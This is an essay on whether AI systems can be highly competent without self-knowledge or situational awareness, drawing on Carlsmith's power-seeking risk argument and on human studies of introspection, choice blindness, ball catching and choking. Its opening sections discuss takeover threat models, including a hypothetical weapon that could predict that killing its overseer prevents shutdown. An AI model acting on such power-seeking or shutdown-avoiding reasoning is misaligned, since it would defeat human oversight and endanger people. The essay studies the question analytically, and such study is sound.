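# High competence without accurate self-knowledge or situational awareness

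## What is being claimed, and what argument does it answer?

In AI safety research, situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, together with the ability to use that knowledge. Many researchers who worry about catastrophic risk from AI expect very capable systems to have it. They reason that difficult work in the world requires a system to have accurate information about itself, its overseers and its setting, so developers who want such work done will have reason to build systems that have it. The same information would help a system with bad objectives act against its overseers.

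The opposing claim is that a system can be highly competent without accurate self-knowledge. Competence here means reliable success at a task, measured by results rather than by what the performer can explain. Self-knowledge means true beliefs about one's own processes, dispositions or abilities. If competence depends little enough on self-knowledge, developers could get most of the benefit of capable AI from systems that know little about themselves or their situation. The details of the argument being opposed determine how weak that dependence must be.

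### Three properties and three reasons to expect them together

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out a six-premise argument that ends with AI systems permanently disempowering humanity by 2070. The first premise is that it will become possible and affordable to build systems with three properties:

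- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can count as one.
- Agentic planning: the system has objectives, uses a model of the world to work out which actions would achieve them, and carries out the resulting plans.
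- Strategic awareness: the system's picture of the world is good enough to show, fairly accurately, what would follow if it gained and kept power over people and its surroundings.

Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and Carlsmith offers a rough test for it. A strategically aware planner could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the models behind those predictions to choose its actions. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated the world's best Go players, plans extremely well but fails the test because it models only the game. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too. A language model could have plenty of information about computers and shutdown and still fail, if it never used that information in planning.

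The second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build systems with all three properties. The definitions allow a system to have some of these properties without the others, so this premise needs support. Carlsmith gives three reasons for it.

The main one is usefulness. Selling a product, running an experiment or winning a campaign means choosing actions by their likely results, often in a new situation with little room for trial and error. Strategic awareness is close to a basic capacity to understand what is going on, deal with other agents and notice ways to reach a goal. Companies, armies and governments already pursue power, and if they want AI systems to help, they will want systems that can recognise and use the means of gaining it. Carlsmith extends the point to systems that only give advice or make predictions, since a sophisticated predictor may do better if it plans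 what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

Another reason is that, with available techniques, the most efficient way to automate a task may produce planning or strategic awareness even when the task doesn't call for them. For most useful tasks, there may be little training data, and the best response could be to train one general system with a broad picture of how the world works and then adapt it to each task. Training on large amounts of internet text, in particular, makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its strategic position.

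Finally, the properties may appear as by-products of sophistication. A system optimised hard enough for something as unagentic as predicting text could develop internal planning that its developers neither intended nor noticed. A system may also use a harmless piece of information to infer another that its designers meant to withhold.

Carlsmith counts all three as incentives. In his usage, if flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even when buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. He puts the most weight on usefulness, however, and writes that he would find it a substantial comfort if systems with the three properties turned out not to be uniquely useful. The claim about competence and self-knowledge responds to this part of the argument.

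Carlsmith also lists reasons for doubt. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to need planning or strategic awareness, at least at the levels of performance he knew of. Specialised systems may need less of both than general ones, and a group of limited systems might together do a job that seems to need a single aware planner, such as a chief executive's long-term planning. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their probabilities, and eleven gave a separate figure for the premise about incentives. Their figures ranged from 20% to 90%, and Carlsmith's was 80%. These figures cover planning as well as strategic awareness, so they do not estimate how much self-knowledge a capable system needs.

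One of Carlsmith's doubts is weaker now than in 2021, when he could point out that AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. In a 2025 essay on when to worry about AI systems seeking power, he judged that existing agents already met many of the conditions on agency and motivation, at least in weak forms. He also thought people could probably still get a large amount of useful cognitive work from systems without the relevant strategic or situational awareness.

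### The case that competent systems need to know their situation

The most persuasive version of the usefulness argument comes from Carlsmith's later work, where he imagined a robot butler that lives in a house and does chores. It has to know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, what time it is to schedule appointments, and what its abilities are to judge which requests it can carry out. He argues that the default way to make a good robot butler would be to give it roughly the awareness that a human butler has.

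Much of this also applies to an assistant with no body that works on a person's computer, answers email and arranges events. It needs to know which user it is working for, what the date is and what its actions will affect. It also needs access to live sources, which may also give it information it doesn't need, such as news about the company that built it and how that company trains its models.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion by considering models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people rate highly. If a model can tell what it knows from what it does not, its stated confidence will better match how often it is right. Understanding what people usually want from AI systems will help it follow requests, and understanding its own capabilities will help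 it pick the course of action most likely to succeed. Each of these abilities earns more reward, so training should favour them whether or not anyone set out to teach the model about itself.

This is a strong case because the butler needs each fact in it for an identifiable task. For example, a butler that doesn't know the time will miss appointments, however intelligent it is. But the facts are of different kinds, and none of the butler's chores requires it to know how its neural network computes an answer, which laboratory trained it or what the training rewarded. Carlsmith grants that an assistant might not know which server it runs on or the precise details of the reward process, and that coding, and perhaps some AI safety research, may not need situational awareness at all.

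### Five kinds of knowledge

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several kinds of knowledge as one. At least five are in play, and each applies to a person as well as to a machine:

1. How one's own processing works: what steps lead to an answer or a movement, and what dispositions result.
2. What one is able to do: which tasks one would complete and which one would fail.
3. Which system one is, and where: for an AI system, which model it is, when it is running, in whose hands, and whether in a test or in real use.
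4. What one's overseers want, and what they can see.
5. How power works in the world, which is the subject matter of strategic awareness.

The third kind is self-locating information, which differs from general knowledge. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, explain the difference with a story from analytic philosophy. The actor Brad Pitt wakes up with extreme amnesia and reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt. He learns several facts about Brad Pitt but does not know that he is Brad Pitt. If he reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he will not look for it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a language model could have read a great deal about how laboratories test language models and never apply any of it to itself.

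Definitions of situational awareness draw on these kinds in different proportions. For Berglund and colleagues, a model is situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which stage it is in, and holds both as self-locating knowledge. By that standard, the robot butler could know the time, the position of its body and the limits of its strength and still not be situationally aware. Ngo and colleagues treat situational awareness as a matter of degree. They define it as skill in identifying which general knowledge is relevant to oneself and one's context, and using it to choose actions. Their examples include knowing how supervisors will react to various behaviours, that one is a machine learning system on physical hardware, and which interface connects one to the world. They add that researchers can test for it in behaviour,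 and that it is unrelated to awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense. An argument that starts from the butler's need for a clock and ends with a model that understands its own training therefore switches from one kind of knowledge to another.

Research on language models already suggests that a model can have one kind of knowledge about itself without another. It can know what it is able to do without any view of its own processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a model tells familiar names from unfamiliar ones using separate circuits that model its knowledge, without introspecting on its activations, the internal signals that produce its answers. (Introspection is learning about one's own mental states or processes by a route that outside observers lack.) *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work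 from 2024 in which models showed a robust understanding of their purpose, but their grasp of what they could and could not do was the weakest ability tested.

Even a single kind includes several abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) distinguishes research on whether models can judge their own answers, predict their own behaviour, describe a policy they picked up in training, or detect a concept that experimenters have inserted into their activations. A model could succeed at one of these and fail at another. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Blandfort and Pawar found that the models they tested, including some of the most capable then available, predicted their own behaviour no better than they predicted that of AI agents in general.

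Evidence that a system can do without one kind of knowledge is therefore not evidence that it can do without another. A surgeon who cannot explain how they tie a knot still has to know which patient is on the table. Experiments in which people misreport the reasons for their choices are evidence about the first kind of knowledge, but not the third. AlphaGo shows that a planner can play Go without the fifth kind, but it is not evidence about whether an assistant can do without the second.

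These kinds of knowledge are easier to distinguish in theory than to separate in a machine, because a system may infer knowledge that its task does not require from knowledge that the task does require. Ben Garfinkel, in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, restated this part of Carlsmith's reasoning with the example of an autonomous weapon. Its designers want it to predict all the important effects of its actions, including deaths. It may be very hard to give it that ability and yet leave it unable to predict that killing its overseer would prevent the overseer from shutting it down, since that prediction uses the same reasoning about a different person. Carlsmith replied that the summary was basically in line with what he meant.

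### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that competence does not need self-knowledge has three versions, and arguments for it often establish a weaker version than they appear to. The weakest is that some system succeeds at some task without self-knowledge. A stronger version is that lacking self-knowledge reduces performance only slightly. The strongest is that this holds for the tasks that bring the most economic and strategic advantage.

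For a task *T* and a kind of knowledge *K*, let *P*(with) be the best performance that developers can get on *T*, for a given budget, from a system that has *K*, and let *P*(without) be the best they can get from a system that lacks it. The performance lost by lacking *K* is *P*(with) − *P*(without). The weakest claim requires only that *P*(without) be high for some task. The middle claim requires the difference to be small across ordinary tasks, and the strongest requires it to be small for the tasks on Carlsmith's list, such as research, strategy and persuasion. The difference could even be negative, if attending to itself distracts the system from the task.

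A single success without *K* is enough to prove the weakest claim, that success without *K* is possible. It does not settle the other claims, because an observer who sees only the system without *K* can learn *P*(without) but not how much better a system with *K* would have done. Even a proper comparison of the two systems covers only one task. In Go, the whole position is visible on the board and the rules never change, so a program that knows nothing about its circumstances loses little or nothing. A negotiation has neither of these features, so a result from Go may not apply to it.

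Moreover, Carlsmith's argument is about incentives. A firm in close competition has a reason to supply the missing knowledge even when the system could do without it and it adds only a little performance. Where the knowledge adds nothing, keeping it out may still cost money, if the cheapest training methods put it in. A reply to his main reason therefore has to establish the strongest claim, and a reply to the other two has to show that developers can withhold the knowledge at a tolerable cost.

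### Reasoning from how humans do it

The butler example relies on a comparison with human butlers, and Carlsmith himself gives a reason to be careful with such comparisons. His impression is that people have a "quite poor" track record of inferring what an AI system will need for a task from how humans do it. He found it unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the video game StarCraft in 2021 used the kind of high-level planning one might have expected those tasks to require. Self-driving cars managed with little of the broad understanding of what is going on that driving might have seemed to require. The same reasoning could mislead us about squirrels, which bury nuts for the winter but may have no plan for it.

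The caution weakens some parts of the butler example more than others. Inferring a robot's general awareness from a human butler's is the kind of reasoning that has failed before. The claim that the robot needs to know the time and where its body is doesn't depend on human psychology, because its tasks involve appointments at set times and plants in particular places. Even so, a robot could receive its position as coordinates and steer by them without any wider idea of what it is.

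Carlsmith has also noted the opposite mistake. He thinks confident claims that language models can learn only shallow patterns and cannot really reason have aged badly. Someone who predicts that future systems will not understand their situation, because current ones merely repeat phrases about themselves, may be making a similar mistake.

His caution also applies to evidence on the other side. If the way humans do a task is a poor guide to what an AI system will need, it is also a poor guide to what the system can do without. People and animals that act well with little insight into themselves can prove that such competence is possible, but we need tests on machines to learn how much the same ignorance would impair them.

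## Do people need to know how their own minds work in order to act well?

For almost a century, psychologists have found that people misdescribe how their own minds work. The best-known studies ask people to explain their choices. These studies are useful evidence of how far people misunderstand themselves, but weaker evidence about competence, because most of the choices had no right answer. Studies of physical skills, such as catching a ball, are more direct evidence of whether people can act well without this self-knowledge, because each attempt either succeeds or fails.

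### Explaining a choice

In a consumer survey reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

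Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by observing the process that produced it. For example, the knit of a stocking is a plausible reason to like it, but its place on the table is not. If so, people will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. An outsider with the same common sense should also be able to name the causes of a choice about as well as the person who made it.

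Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. They had women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job and rate the applicant's likeability, sympathy, intelligence and flexibility. They varied five details between readers, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview, to measure how much each detail actually changed the ratings. The readers then estimated how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how much each detail would matter from one-line descriptions.

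To compare these estimates with the real effects, the experimenters used a correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. For pairs of values *x* and *y*, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the points fall exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no straight-line relation, and −1 when they fall exactly on a descending line. It ignores scale, so a reader who overstated every influence by the same proportion would still score 1.

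For ratings of intelligence, the readers' estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

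They acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In some other experiments, people may have been right that something else mattered more than the factor under study. They also questioned people only seconds or minutes after the event, so the results do not show that people could never report accurately, for instance with training.

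*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical rereading of the stocking case, goes further and argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself, and introspection with reasoning and looking back. On this view, a shopper could know that they had compared four pairs and chosen the one that seemed finest, and be ignorant only of why it seemed finest. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but the shopper still has a false belief about what their choices depend on, and self-knowledge includes knowing that, however one comes to know it.

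### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues describe an experiment they first reported in 2005. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the chosen photograph for the rejected one, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers included those detected only in later interviews. Johansson and colleagues call this failure "choice blindness".

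Many participants gave fluent reasons for preferring a face they had just turned down. In a follow-up with 80 people, the researchers compared 163 explanations of swapped photographs with 228 explanations of real choices, using word counts and a statistical measure of meaning, and found very few differences. They have suggested that explanations of real choices may also be confabulated (sincere but false). The similar wording is weak evidence for this, because people can praise the eyes or nose of any face, so true and invented explanations could easily sound alike.

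The detection rate was also low in at least one other setting. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, who reported 16.9% of the swaps as they happened. Only 12 people reported any. When later asked whether there had been problems with the task, 12 more described the swaps, although the researchers warn that some of these reports may have been guesses.

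In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether the silent participants had failed to notice the swaps or had noticed and said nothing. They measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. In the main experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen, and each saw eight swaps. They reported 56% of the swaps at once. Afterwards, the researchers explained the manipulation, showed them all the pairs and asked which had involved a swap. Participants picked out 84% of the swaps and wrongly picked only about 3% of the other pairs. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they did not mention at the time.

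Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a swap during the task. Nine of them said they had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for choices they had not made. If they knew at the time that the picture was wrong, they were playing along rather than confabulating.

This doesn't fully explain the original result. Grassi and colleagues used no card trick, showed each swapped picture for five seconds before asking for reasons, and swapped half of the pictures that people had to explain. Those conditions make swaps easier to catch, as the 56% suggests. Someone who learns about the swaps may also work out afterwards which pictures they had rejected, even if they noticed nothing at the time, and pupils might widen at a mismatch that the person never consciously notices. Still, the 13% now looks more like a minimum for what people noticed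 than an estimate of it.

### When people describe their choices accurately

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They ran five studies with 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers. Each chooser decided 100 times between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby.

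A simple model of such a choice gives each attribute a weight for how much it matters to the chooser. If *x*₁ to *x*₉ are a home's scores on the nine attributes and *w*₁ to *w*₉ are the weights, then the home's value is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

and the chooser takes the home with the higher value. According to Morris and colleagues, comparable work in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone chose in this way. In their own data only 40% did. The rest used shortcuts, such as going by one decisive attribute or treating every attribute they cared about as equally important. The researchers therefore looked for the method and weights that best fitted each person's choices, and compared them with what the person reported.

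For the average person, reported and fitted weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because around half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and needed only to name it. Fewer people did this with films. Without the people who relied on a single attribute, the correlations were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues had also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. The scientists' average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

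People were less accurate about how they chose. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had and had not used, compared with about one in six expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate.

The studies also included the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Each observer saw all the choices of one participant, and earned money for working out that person's weights and method. The observers' average correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So the choosers knew something that their choices did not reveal, and Morris and colleagues think that introspection is the likeliest source. Memories of earlier choices could have helped as well, but people with more experience of renting homes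 or picking films were no more accurate. (Researchers have since run a matching experiment on language models.)

These results conflict less with the stocking display than they seem to. A table of nine attributes lists every likely cause of the choice, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when causes are noticeable and plausible. Nobody in the newer studies had to detect an influence as odd as an object's position in a display. The disagreement is over why people are accurate. Nisbett and Wilson attributed it to shared common sense, but participants' advantage over observers suggests that common sense is not the whole explanation.

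Attention may account for some of the difference. Morris, who led the newer studies, proposes in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) that people often miss their own mental processes because they are attending to something else, just as viewers can miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through a scene. He calls the evidence for this circumstantial, but his participants were told at the outset to pay attention to how they made their choices, and the shoppers were not. If he is right, much of people's ignorance about themselves is habit, and they could correct it with training. The fact that they usually get by without correcting it would then be mild evidence that everyday life doesn't require this knowledge.

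### Skill alongside a false theory

Most of these people were doing tasks at which they couldn't clearly succeed or fail. No choice among four identical pairs of stockings was better than another, and there was likewise no right face or film to prefer. The main experiment by Grassi and colleagues did have right answers, because participants tried to pick the photograph with the higher rating in a competition, but the researchers were studying whether people noticed the swaps, not how well they picked. The experiments therefore show how well people know the sources of their preferences, but very little about whether not knowing them makes anyone worse at a task.

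An older experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss, does include a measure of success. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. Once they were stuck, he wandered past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord, swung it and caught it as it came near. When asked how they had thought of this, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Maier had earlier given some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited that hint for their solution and denied that the real one had helped.

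Ball catching is a clearer case because researchers know in some detail what a catcher does. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, studied how people decide whether to run forwards or backwards for a ball coming straight towards them. Catchers use their angle of gaze, which is how far above the horizontal they are looking as they follow the ball.

Suppose that someone throws a ball from the height of the catcher's eyes, and ignore air resistance. The ball moves forward at speed *u*, gravity is *g*, and the ball returns to eye height after a time *T*. At time *t*, its height above the catcher's eyes is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*). If the catcher is standing exactly where it will come down, it still has a distance *u*(*T* − *t*) to travel. The tangent of the angle of gaze α is the height divided by the distance, and (*T* − *t*) cancels:

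tan α = gt / 2u

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate, so the angle keeps rising, but more and more slowly. For a ball that covers 8 metres in one second, the angle is about 9° after a quarter of a second, 17° after half a second, 25° after three quarters and 32° on arrival. The ball starts to fall after half a second, but the catcher's gaze keeps rising because the ball is getting closer.

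For a catcher who is standing too far back, the ball drops to eye height while it is still some way off, so the angle rises and then falls to zero. For one who is too far forward, the ball passes overhead and the angle climbs faster and faster. Reed and colleagues note that all three patterns survive wind resistance. A catcher can use them without calculating where the ball will land:

1. Follow the ball with the eyes, and run so that the angle of gaze keeps rising at a decreasing rate.
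2. If the angle starts to fall while running forwards, the ball is going to drop in front, so speed up.
3. If the rise starts to accelerate while running forwards, the ball is going to land behind, so slow down.
4. When running backwards, make the opposite corrections, and continue until the ball arrives.

Someone who does this and can run fast enough reaches the landing point at the same moment as the ball. In films of people catching balls, this account explains 99% of the variation.

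Almost nobody knows that they do it. Reed and colleagues asked 18 people, all of whom rated themselves above average at ball games, how they would know which way to run. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the angle of gaze. He worked it out on the spot, and his theory of how catchers use it was wrong. The others either credited experience or said they judged from the highest point of the ball's flight. A spectator at the side can easily see when the ball reaches that point, but the catcher cannot.

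The researchers then explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change for balls on various paths. The students were as much as 98% accurate for some paths but only 28% accurate for a ball caught at eye level, and they were equally confident about all of them. Most thought their gaze would go up and then down, as the ball does, but anyone who ran so as to make that happen would miss the ball.

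In a last experiment, nine students caught balls while thinking about their gaze. After each throw, they chose one of seven descriptions of how it had moved. For the catch nearest eye level, one student chose correctly. Six chose "up and then constant", which was close, since the rise does slow down. Nine people is a small sample, but the other two chose a description in which the gaze drops sharply at the last moment, although they had just made the catch and video showed that their gaze had risen throughout.

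### What a catcher still has to know

Catching a ball is difficult, yet people do it without knowing how, and often while believing a false account of how they do it. This is enough to prove the weakest version of the claim that competence does not need self-knowledge. These experiments did not compare them with catchers who had the right theory, so it is unknown whether, or how much, their ignorance makes them worse at catching.

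Reed and colleagues suggest that ignorance may even help. The common theory of catching sounds logical, but people would miss the catch if they ran according to it, so it is useful that the theory can't influence the skill. This is a reason to protect a skill from false beliefs, but it doesn't show that a true belief would do harm. The effect of attending to one's own movements is a separate question.

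A catcher does need to see the ball, register whether their eyes are tilting up or down, and know that they are trying to catch the ball, not avoid it. A fielder deciding whether to go for the catch or wait for the bounce also needs some idea of how fast they can run. None of the studies took away this sort of knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about their own attention, feelings and plans.

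In one of the studies, knowing that they were in a laboratory experiment seems to have changed what people did. Nine people kept quiet about the wrong pictures because they thought the pictures were part of the experiment. In a restaurant, they would presumably have sent back a wrong dish.

A machine version of the catching task separates the two kinds of knowledge more clearly. Reed and colleagues describe an artificial neural network whose only input was the changing angle of gaze and whose only output was an acceleration, forwards or backwards. After about 50 generations, each produced from the most successful variants of the one before, the network was very good at intercepting the ball and ran the way people do. Its design gave it no theory of catching, true or false, but without the angle of gaze it would have had no information about which way to run.

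Catching a ball is also unusually easy to do well without self-knowledge, because the catcher can use the angle of their gaze at every moment to speed up or slow down. Someone planning a research programme or a negotiation may wait months to learn that a judgement was mistaken. Until then, they have to decide how far to trust it, which requires some knowledge of their own abilities.

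## Does watching oneself help or harm expert skill?

People can catch a ball while believing a false theory of how they do it. Some sports psychologists go further and claim that experts perform worse at practised skills when they pay attention to their own movements. If so, experts might do better by ignoring how their skill works, but they wouldn't have to be ignorant of it. A golfer can know a great deal about their swing without thinking about it during a putt.

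### Typing without knowing where the keys are

In 2010 the psychologists Liu, Crump and Logan found that fast typists have poor explicit knowledge (knowledge they can put into words or show on request) of where the keys are. A later study by Logan's group, described in Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'* (2013), also found that skilled typists could not identify the positions of many keys on a standard keyboard.

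Logan's group found that novice typists don't appear to learn the key positions explicitly, so typists who can't recall the layout may never have known it. This differs from a standard account of learning, which Paul Fitts and Michael Posner published in 1967, in which beginners follow rules that they hold in mind and the skill later comes to run without conscious control. For typing, at least, explicit knowledge may be unnecessary even at the start.

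This is an imperfect example of missing self-knowledge, because a key's position is a fact about the keyboard as well as about what the typist's fingers do. Typists who can't say where the B key is presumably still know that they can type, and roughly how well.

### Attending to technique

In 1992 the psychologist Rich Masters proposed that attention can undo the effects of practice. On his account, practice joins the steps of a skill into a single unit that runs by itself. When performers attend to the steps, the unit breaks into smaller pieces like those a beginner uses. They then have to start each piece separately, which is slower and adds a chance of error at each join. If a golf swing had ten joins, each with a 2% chance of going wrong, about 18% of swings would contain an error.

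Masters called this return to conscious control "reinvestment" and expected it to happen under stress. Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr developed a similar theory, explicit monitoring. They concluded from golf-putting experiments in 2001 that people choke under pressure because they pay too much attention to a well-learned skill, Scientific American reported.

Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002), in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, tested the effect of attention without adding pressure. They asked 21 experienced golfers to putt from 1.2 to 1.5 metres and stop the ball on a target. For 20 putts, the golfers monitored their swing and said "stop" when the club head came to rest. For another 20, they listened to recorded tones and said "tone" when they heard a particular one. The balls stopped an average of 19.4 cm from the target when the golfers monitored their swing and 13.7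 cm away when they listened for tones. In practice putts with no extra task, the average was 15.1 cm, not significantly different from the result with tones.

In a second experiment, 20 right-footed students dribbled a football around six cones. Ten had played competitively for at least eight years, and the other ten had less than two years of organised experience. In one condition, the players attended to the foot they were using, and whenever a tone sounded they said which side of it had just touched the ball. In the other, they listened to a list of words and repeated the word "thorn" each time it came up. Their average times, in seconds, were:

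| Players and foot | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, right | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novice, right | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novice, left | 9.30 | 10.47 |

Attending to the right foot slowed the experienced players by 1.8 seconds, but attending to the weaker left foot made them 1.2 seconds faster. Novices tended to be faster when they attended to either foot. This fits the theory if the experienced players' right-footed skill was the only one that had become automatic. The samples are small, though, and each player did only two runs for each entry in the table.

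Another weakness of the golf experiment is that only the golfers who monitored their swing had to time a spoken word to the end of it. Beilock and Gray (2012) compared more similar tasks in *From attentional control to attentional spillover*. Golfers in both conditions heard a sound during the stroke and judged either its pitch or when it had occurred within part of the swing. Experts again putted least accurately when they had to attend to the swing.

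Toner and Moran (*In praise of conscious awareness*, 2014) cite similar results from other experiments in baseball, football and golf, but doubt that self-attention always disrupts expert skill. They object that the experimenters asked athletes to focus on features of their movement that they may never have practised focusing on, so the harm could come from doing something unfamiliar. It is also hard to see how golfers could use the information they were told to collect, since the ball has already gone when the club comes to rest.

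A training experiment by Beilock and Carr, described in Discover's *Why we crack under pressure*, gives this objection some support. They taught golf to 54 people. One group trained normally, another trained while recorded words distracted them, and the third trained in front of a video camera that kept them aware of themselves. When Beilock later tested all three groups, only the camera group did as well as they had when not being tested. She took this as evidence that self-consciousness is what harms people under pressure. If she is right, the result also suggests that people can get used to being self-conscious.

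Choking in competition is weaker evidence for explicit monitoring because it has other possible causes. Worry may use up attention that the task needs, or high stakes may make people too agitated (Yu, 2015, *Choking under pressure*). Some experts may not choke at all. *Performance under pressure in skill tasks* (Ötting, Deutscher and colleagues, 2020) analysed 32,274 throws by professional darts players and found no evidence that pressure made the players perform better or worse.

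### A correction to a related claim

A larger body of research examines where people should direct their attention while they move. They can focus internally, on the body (such as the arms during a golf swing), or externally, on the movement's intended effect (such as the motion of the club). *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (Chua et al., 2021) combined dozens of published experiments and concluded that an external focus was better. Coaches and therapists now widely recommend it.

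McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, reanalysed the same data and found almost no average benefit to performance. They measured the benefit with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. For two separate groups with *n* people in total, average scores *M*(external) and *M*(internal), and a pooled standard deviation *s*, it is approximately

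g = [(M(external) − M(internal)) / s] × [1 − 3 / (4n − 9)]

The second bracket corrects slightly for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the difference. Researchers use variants of the formula when they test the same people twice.

Chua and colleagues had estimated *g* at 0.26 for performance, and the reanalysis reduced this to 0.01. In Beilock's golf study, the standard deviation of the golfers' average distances from the target, pooled over the two conditions, was about 4.3 cm. For these golfers, a *g* of 0.26 would mean stopping the ball about 1.1 cm closer to the target, and a *g* of 0.01 would mean less than half a millimetre closer. The actual difference between the two conditions was 5.7 cm, or more than one standard deviation.

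The estimates differ because of publication bias. If researchers are more likely to publish experiments that favour an external focus, the average of the published results will be too high. McKay and colleagues averaged 36 statistical models, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. The models made different assumptions about whether an external focus has an effect, whether the effect varies between studies and what kind of selective publication, if any, took place. The data strongly supported the models that assumed publication bias. The 95% credible interval for *g* ran from 0 to 0.17, which means that the true average has a 95% probability of being in that range if the models are sound.

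McKay and colleagues estimated that the true effect varies widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.40 between studies. If the effects follow a bell curve, *g* would be above 0.4 or below −0.4 in about a third of cases. An internal focus might therefore be better in nearly as many situations as an external one, but the researchers don't know which situations those are. They also warn that they may have overcorrected for bias.

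These results don't directly test Beilock's claim. Her distracted golfers were listening to tones unrelated to putting, so they did not have an external focus in the relevant sense. Her other condition, in which golfers monitored the club, is hard to classify. Beilock and colleagues liken it to an internal focus, but McKay uses attention to the club as an example of an external one. The pooled studies also did not have to use experts. Explicit monitoring theory predicts that attention to technique will harm experts and help beginners, and these effects could cancel out in an average.

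The reanalysis is still a reason to doubt the size of Beilock's effects, which come from small experiments in a closely related field. Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the replicability of sports and exercise science research*, repeated published studies and found substantially smaller effects. One of the original studies had reported that an external focus benefits runners, and FORRT's replication atlas lists the new attempt as a failure in its entry *Further Evidence for an External Focus of Attention in Running*. In *A proximal external focus does not benefit skilled skiers*, skilled young skiers' slalom times also did not differ significantly between internal, external and control conditions. Attending to technique has harmed experts' performance in several experiments and sports, so the effect is probably real in some conditions, but it may well be smaller than the golf result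 suggests.

### What experts think about

Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about how much experts think while they act. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that experts do what the situation requires without comparing alternatives. Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, argues that experts often think about what they are doing and that this generally does not make them worse. Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain propose that experts consciously follow the situation and choose a strategy, while automatic processes handle most of the details of movement.

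Toner and Moran emphasise improvement, because an athlete whose movements were completely automatic would find it hard to correct a fault in them. After winning eight medals at the Beijing Olympics, for example, Michael Phelps changed his freestyle technique to try to sprint faster. Injury and ageing also force athletes to relearn movements. Researchers have helped javelin throwers and swimmers do this by making them more aware of how their current movement feels different from the one they want.

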